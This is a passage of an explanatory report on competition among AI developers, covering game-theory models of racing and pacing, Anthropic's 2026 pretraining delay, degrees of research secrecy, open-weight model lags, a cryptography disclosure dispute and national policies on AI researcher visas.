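In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond to each other. A firm that develops at full speed adds 1 to its capability each year. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises by g each year, where g is between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a yearly rate of disaster, λ, called the hazard. A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10 percent chance of disaster in a year. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the arithmetic is simplest if it is constant.

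Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β a year. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, it grows by only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Firms discount future profits at rate r. For two firms that start level at the threshold, each dollar of current yearly profit makes:

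- joint pacing worth 1 / (r − g(α − β));
- joint racing worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Racing is worth less than pacing when the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.1.

That figure compares what the firms get if they both race with what they get if they both pace. It does not say what a firm should do when its rival races regardless. If both firms slow down, each loses some growth of its own but benefits from its rival's slower growth. A leader that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here. So racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds 0.25. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at 0.1, the same point at which it becomes better for both. With a discount rate of 0.3, the three regions look like this:

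| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

The middle region is a stag hunt played over time. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, when it would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start. The firms can sustain pacing if each responds to any departure from it by racing from then on.

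When the hazard is low, racing makes both firms richer, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else may still be worse off. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted some of society's losses too.

Faster safety research also makes pacing more attractive in the model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Firms also have more reason to pace if they start early. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

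### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. The threat to race is then a much weaker deterrent, because the firm that cheated keeps its lead and the resulting extra profit.

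Firms in the middle region can therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.15, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, barely inside the region, the maximum is about four months. Above 0.25, firms can pace however long the lag is. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real hazard, but they show that secrecy does the most harm where the case for pacing is only slightly stronger than the case for racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

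More information about rivals made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here it makes restraint easier, because firms learn something different and can act on it later. Armstrong's teams learn how strong they are just before a single decision, and a team that discovers it is behind, or only just ahead, cuts its precautions. In the present model, a firm learns whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can punish it for speeding up. An inspector who reports only that a company is keeping to the pace would therefore be useful, but one who also reveals how close the company is to a breakthrough might frighten its rivals into hurrying.

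### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader could also share knowledge with its rival if the rival agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, explores such a deal. In its scenario, two states do research year after year without knowing how many discoveries separate them from "transformative AI". The first to reach it gains a lasting benefit and the other suffers a lasting loss. Any research may also cause an accident that harms both.

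Under the deal, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. In return the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for the research, the leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal.

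The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard determines whether they can agree. When everyday advances in AI bring only modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up, sometimes without being offered anything. When those advances bring larger benefits and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and only a moderate gap allows a deal. In one worked example, both states cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is only one, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

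Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the AI laggard agrees to let its rival be the first to reach the most powerful technology of all, and suffers a permanent loss when that happens. A state that expected to be dominated would be unlikely to sign, and might attack the leader instead, as second-placed teams in Intelligence Rising often did. The model does not include the option to attack, but it does show that a state can share research for a competitive reason, since the leader in this deal gives its discoveries away to win.

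### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff, the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When each laboratory spends 50 percent of its computing power on this research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project example and uses them as illustrations. A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

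The laboratories race because each counts only part of the hazard it adds. With three laboratories, each weighs a third of the added hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of winning the market. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it would cut the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. The difference grows with the number of laboratories. Two laboratories would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, while four would spend 95 percent, the model's maximum.

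If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. They do so because, with one competitor gone, each already has a better chance of winning and gains less from extra speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement if all three adopted the 0.06 percent share. If one laboratory alone cuts its share to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

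If every laboratory published all its research immediately, this would work as well as the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them equally, so none would have a private reason to hurry. Gan points out that real companies release their findings late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published. Overcoming these obstacles is much harder than releasing a model's weights.

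Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, it does not slow the race but can still make it safer. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, even though the laboratories would race faster.

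These results depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also set the market's reward for speed at whatever value makes laboratories choose the 50 percent share, rather than measuring it. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no reward for speed produces that share. The advantage of a common rule over one company's restraint is easier to trust than the exact percentages, because it follows from each company bearing only part of the danger.

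### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic provided a real example of holding back on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's head, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how closely a model's aims match what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

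Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports AI Futures Project modelling of a different effect, the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The delay is this short because Anthropic's other research continues. Both assessments may be right, as a company can lose six weeks in the market while the technology as a whole loses only a few days. The estimate leaves out any security and alignment gains Anthropic makes during those weeks.

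The 14-day wait may matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

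A company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not give up six weeks without getting something in return. Amodei attributes such restraint to the rewards of behaving responsibly, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In the stag hunt described earlier, if such rewards raised the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to more than 1, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he admits that the method works best for a leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for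 safety.

RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suggested a reason for Anthropic not to hold back much more on its own. Suppose Anthropic believes that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else does. By its own estimate, stopping would then make the world more dangerous. The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh leave this out because they treat all developers as equally careful. The argument is dangerous, though, because every company can believe it about itself, in which case none would stop.

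In the first days after the announcement, nobody could tell whether it had changed what rivals do. Gan's model suggests that they would hardly react to so small a step, because at its standard parameter values a slight slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is willing to hold back slows down only after catching up, and runs at full speed until then. A burst of activity at OpenAI or Google this winter would therefore not prove that Anthropic's restraint had failed. What they do after catching up would be better evidence.

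Rivals also need to know that the delay is real. Another reader of the post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. A third, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably reveal a fake delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access. If they could confirm publicly that pretraining had stopped, a rival would have a better reason to slow down too.

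## Closed research

Closed research comes in degrees. Hardly any developer publishes everything or nothing, and outsiders lose a different ability with each item it keeps back.

| What the developer withholds | What outsiders cannot do |
|---|---|
| Results | Learn what the researchers found, including failures and dangers |
| Methods | Repeat the work without rediscovering how to do it |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from |
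| Weights | Run, inspect or modify the model on their own computers |
| Access to the model | Use it at all, even by paying |
| The model's existence | Ask about it |

Developers freely mix open and closed practices. For example, Google DeepMind has described a mathematical assistant called AI co-mathematician, but outsiders cannot use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists it as unreleased.

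Research can also be closed to some groups and open to others. A company can hide a method from rivals, customers or most of its own staff, and sanctions can keep researchers at certain institutions out of a conference that is open to everyone else. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

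### Reasons for closing

A company may close its research to keep a commercial lead. If it finds a cheaper way to train models, rivals who copy the method can cut their prices too. A government may want research closed so that its own companies and armed forces have something that foreign ones lack. Either may also withhold a dangerous finding, such as a working attack on software that hospitals use.

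OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

Executives are seldom so frank, so outsiders usually have to infer the motive from what a developer does. One clue is who still gets access. A company protecting its lead shuts out rivals of every nationality and lets in paying customers. A government seeking national advantage lets domestic rivals share with one another but excludes foreigners, which is roughly what Anthropic recommends in its scenarios for 2028. People worried about a dangerous finding have reason to tell anyone who can repair the damage, including competitors and foreigners.

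The scope and length of secrecy can also be evidence of the motive for it. Someone worried about danger can publish the harmless parts immediately and the rest after the weakness is fixed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In December, the company withheld its methods for finding weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Fear of misuse explains the difference, while a wish to keep its techniques from competitors would have been a reason to withhold both.

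These clues can mislead. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is itself dangerous will want to withhold even a harmless-looking training trick, and this looks the same to an outsider as guarding a commercial lead.

### From open publication to secrecy

Large companies used to publish much of their best AI research, as Google did with the transformer in 2017. When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In private they expected this to change. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI released in 2024, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

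OpenAI then closed its research in stages. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released that version in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it described the size and training data of GPT-3 in a paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's technical description as well as its weights.

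In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to newspaper excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now.

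DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. A six-month delay could in principle give people time to deal with a danger, but an unflattering comparison threatens only Google's sales. The newspaper's account relies on unnamed scientists, some of whom had left, but it fits the commercial pressure on DeepMind at the time, when investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

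Meta was the best-known exception among large American companies because it let people download its Llama models. But Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark model, from April 2026, as available only through the company's servers.

### How closed the leading companies are now

Stanford researchers and their colleagues publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The index has 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much energy it used in training. It measures disclosure rather than sharing, so a company can score well without releasing its weights.

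In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, ten companies scored an average of 37. Meta scored highest and Amazon lowest, with 12 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). In 2024 the average for 14 companies was 58. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) attributes part of that score to the researchers' requests, which led each company to disclose new information on an average of 16 indicators. In the latest edition the average fell to 40, and companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

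The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates the change, because the 2025 edition used revised indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which the new entrants cannot explain. Meta still offered weights for download that year, so its low score also shows that a company with open weights may disclose little else.

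Companies differ greatly in openness. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM highest. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. But the scores also vary with the type of customer. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for information that the public does not think to request. If so, incentives matter more than Stanford HAI suggests.

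The index covers flagship models that companies have announced, but companies also use models the public cannot see. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they reported in 2026, but they did not say exactly when, so outsiders cannot tell how long those models had existed.

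The American government sees more of companies' closed research than the public does. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. The models are less closed in one sense, because someone outside the company can object to a release. But rivals cannot see the NSA's checks, so the checks do little to reassure a competitor who fears a secret advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that fear makes pacing harder.

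### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined the potential benefits and risks of sharing. He separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each has different effects.

He expected greater openness to be mostly good for society in the short run. Any number of people can use an algorithm at the same time, so restricting access deprives some people of its benefits without leaving more for anyone else. Secrecy also leads researchers to waste effort rediscovering what others already know.

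In the long run, sharing could weaken the incentive to do research, since a company earns less from a discovery it gives away. Bostrom observed that companies were publishing a great deal anyway, out of self-interest. Many good researchers wanted to publish and might refuse a job that prevented it. Sutskever confirmed this recruitment motive in an email. Companies also needed their own active researchers to make use of discoveries made elsewhere, and free software could increase demand for their other products. Self-interest also helps explain why the laboratories later became more secretive. Once they could sell access to a model directly, the secrets behind it became worth more than the goodwill they had earned by publishing.

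Bostrom's main worry about openness was its effect on a race. Suppose a safety method would delay a system by six months. A leader that is eight months ahead can use the method and still finish first. If it publishes its research and its lead shrinks to two months, it has to give up either the method or first place. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could therefore make the last stage of development more dangerous. Openness about safety techniques and goals does not have this drawback, and Bostrom thought it was probably beneficial.

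Secrecy also creates a danger by making it easier for a small group to control powerful AI alone. Bostrom also thought that whether sharing research is better overall might depend on whose welfare counts. Sharing would probably bring advanced AI sooner, which matters a great deal to people who might otherwise die before it arrives. For the far larger number of people who may live later, it matters more that AI arrives safely than that it arrives early.

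Gan's and Bostrom's results differ because they concern different amounts of sharing. In Gan's model, the race stops if every laboratory publishes everything immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Bostrom's case is partial openness, which shortens the leader's lead but leaves the prize for finishing first. Real companies are much closer to Bostrom's case.

His argument for secrecy also depends on the leader using its lead for safety and on secrecy preserving that lead. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example of a company using some of its lead this way. But America's frontier companies keep their best methods secret, and Amodei says they are still rarely more than a few months apart.

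### How much time secrecy buys

Open-weight models offer a rough test of whether secrecy slows rivals, because their developers are mostly trying to catch up with closed models whose weights and training methods they cannot see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far behind they are, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of which use questions that are not public.

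| Source | What the tests measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6 to 7 months |
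| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The lag measured on private tests may be more accurate, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without improving the model much. Even so, every estimate of the lag is under a year.

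Methods can spread quickly even when a company tries to keep them secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems step by step. OpenAI hid those steps from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but the release showed rivals that such a model was possible and gave them a direction for their own research. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained R1.

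Followers need less computing power than leaders. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing power as training GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

The lag is an imperfect measure of what secrecy achieves. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, which would slow them even if they knew every American method. But some of them reportedly learn from closed models by collecting the models' answers, which tighter secrecy about methods would not stop. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a model for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the company has been ahead for seven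 months.

Secrecy therefore seems to delay the spread of a method by months. That can be worth a great deal to a company, which can charge higher prices in the meantime, and it can be long enough to repair a dangerous flaw. But secrecy alone is unlikely to let a government keep an important method from foreign armies for a decade.

### Open weights as a way to compete

A company that is behind can release its model's weights to compete, even though the release looks like cooperation. Few customers will pay a high price for the second-best model. If the company gives the model away, customers may adopt it because it is cheap, programmers build tools around it, and the leader comes under pressure to cut its prices. The company can charge later for newer versions or for running the model.

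American companies also give away weaker models and keep their better ones to sell. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores nine points below GPT-5, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and its April 2026 successor, GPT-5.5.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees called China's open models a security risk. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes open weights as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate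 separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The committees have solid evidence that American companies like Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

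The chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Airbnb can keep running a downloaded model without spare parts, even if Alibaba goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is disruptive but less so than rebuilding a telephone network. Customers are more exposed if they want the next version and it is closed or expensive. Alibaba already sells some models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its servers. The chairmen's point about tracing is stronger, since people can modify and rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

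They also worry about what the models can do. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could write complete programs for breaking into computers about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This danger would exist whatever Zhipu's motives for releasing the model, so it is an argument about openness rather than about China.

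The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their 12 recommendations also include an American open-weight programme (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026), which would answer one competitive use of openness with another. In August, the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Both sides have an obvious interest in the dispute. The Chinese strategy has a competitive motive, at least as far as state policy shapes it, but it also gives American companies useful models for free. Whether or not the models count as a global public good, American users can benefit from them while American developers lose customers.

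### The cryptography dispute

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secret. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, and they told the US government. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

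On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not say which systems the discoveries affected. The NSA and two other government bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

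The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper also reported that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei likewise reports that the administration requested a pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

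The dispute involves two easily confused decisions, whether to publish a discovery and whether to look for it at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) separates them. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, because people need time to repair them. She opposes slowing the research because cryptographers trust a system when many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

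The day after her essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that cited her but did not announce a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Their statement supports Goldwasser's point about containment, since two companies found weaknesses independently. A third could do the same and might not tell anyone. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because engineers are already replacing old methods with new ones. His argument applies best to schemes like HAWK that few people use yet. Publishing a flaw in a method that banks still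 rely on would help attackers long before every bank had replaced it.

Even publishing a security fix can help an attacker. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This may be why the NSA told people to change their cryptography without identifying the flaws.

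The argument for also pausing the research is that nobody can steal a discovery from a company that hasn't made it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. A pause would help if theft is likely and other laboratories are far from making the discovery. If they are close, a pause mostly leaves defenders less time to prepare. The estimates for hacking ability suggest that open models are four to seven months behind, and closed Chinese models may be closer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The discovery might stay secret long enough for them to finish, but probably not long enough for every hospital and small bank to do the same.

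The secrecy here is mostly due to the danger of disclosure. The two companies are fierce rivals, yet they issued a joint statement and withheld the same kinds of information, which gave neither an advantage over the other. The NSA's motives are harder to judge because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a secret weakness in foreign communications would be valuable to it. But its public warning encourages foreigners as well as Americans to abandon the weak methods, which makes the weaknesses less useful for spying. The joint statement mentions reporting the weaknesses to the US government but to no one else. Banks in Brazil and India use much of the same cryptography, so if their governments also received the details in time to act, that would be good evidence that the secrecy was meant to protect everyone.

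## National policies to attract and keep AI researchers

A company can restrict access to its code and model weights, but researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Governments that want to lead in AI therefore try to influence where researchers live. They have four kinds of policy for doing so, and one government may use several at once.

| Policy | Whom it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
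| Attracting | Researchers abroad | China's K visa for young scientists |
| Retaining | Researchers already in the country | American permission for foreign science graduates to work for up to three years after a degree |
| Excluding | Foreigners who want to come | American entry limits on some Chinese graduate students |
| Preventing departure | The country's own people | Reported Chinese travel approval for AI staff |

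The first two give a researcher an option that she can turn down, while the other two take an option away.

### Visas and grants for newcomers

Since 1 October 2025, China has offered the K visa to young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. China's national science foundation also gives young scientists working abroad up to 3 million yuan (a little over $400,000) if they take a full-time post in China. The grant mainly brings Chinese scientists home. A study described in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) found that China was still having trouble recruiting foreign researchers.

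In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe for Science, a €500 million programme for 2025 to 2027 that includes seven-year grants. Britain followed in June with a £54 million Global Talent Fund, which covers relocation and research costs for an expected 60 to 80 people over five years. Neither programme is only for AI. Since 2020 the United Arab Emirates has offered ten-year residence to people with specialised degrees in AI, without requiring an employer to sponsor them.

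These grants are small by the standards of the AI industry. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers more than the entire British fund. Grants of this size may persuade a professor to change universities, but they are unlikely to attract many people from frontier companies.

### The American visa fee

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. Employers apply for it, and each year the government offers 65,000, plus 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees. According to Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026), the fees were previously about $2,000 to $5,000. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. It applied to workers hired from outside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026).

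In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was an illegal tax and stopped the government from collecting it. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid*). The administration renewed the fee in September anyway (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

Meanwhile the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, which Reuters reported could become final by the end of 2026. Under DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), employers would pay it on every petition that counts towards the annual limits. This change in scope matters more than the extra $3,265, because a company could avoid the first fee by hiring a foreigner who had just graduated from an American university. Under the proposal, a company would also have to pay the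 fee to hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford, so the policy would make it harder to keep people as well as to attract them. Universities would not pay, because their H-1B workers do not count towards the limits.

By late February 2026, about 70 employers had paid the original fee, for a total of 85 applications. Most employers therefore seem to have found a way around the fee or done without the worker. Reuters also reports that employers registered for about 344,000 visas in 2025, down more than 25 percent from 2024. The fee cannot explain that fall, because employers register in March and Trump did not announce the fee until September.

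The visa fee may affect AI research less than other industries. A frontier company can easily afford $103,265 for a researcher it already pays millions. It might even benefit, because employers registered for about four times as many visas as were available in 2025, and the fee would deter some of them. A start-up or a hospital with its own AI group would find the fee much harder to pay.

Trump and other critics of the visa say companies use it to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. DHS's stated reason for charging companies is to help pay for the immigration system. Neither argument has much to do with a race against China. A government that cared only about staying ahead in AI would have little reason to charge its own companies for hiring the world's best engineers.

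Rivalry with China is a clearer motive for a proclamation Trump issued in his first term. Since June 2020 it has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the American government links to China's military technology programme. Damien Ma, who directs research at the think tank Carnegie China, wants Washington to withdraw it. He argues that American progress at the frontier depends heavily on top researchers from China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Washington Post article.

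### Chinese limits on leaving

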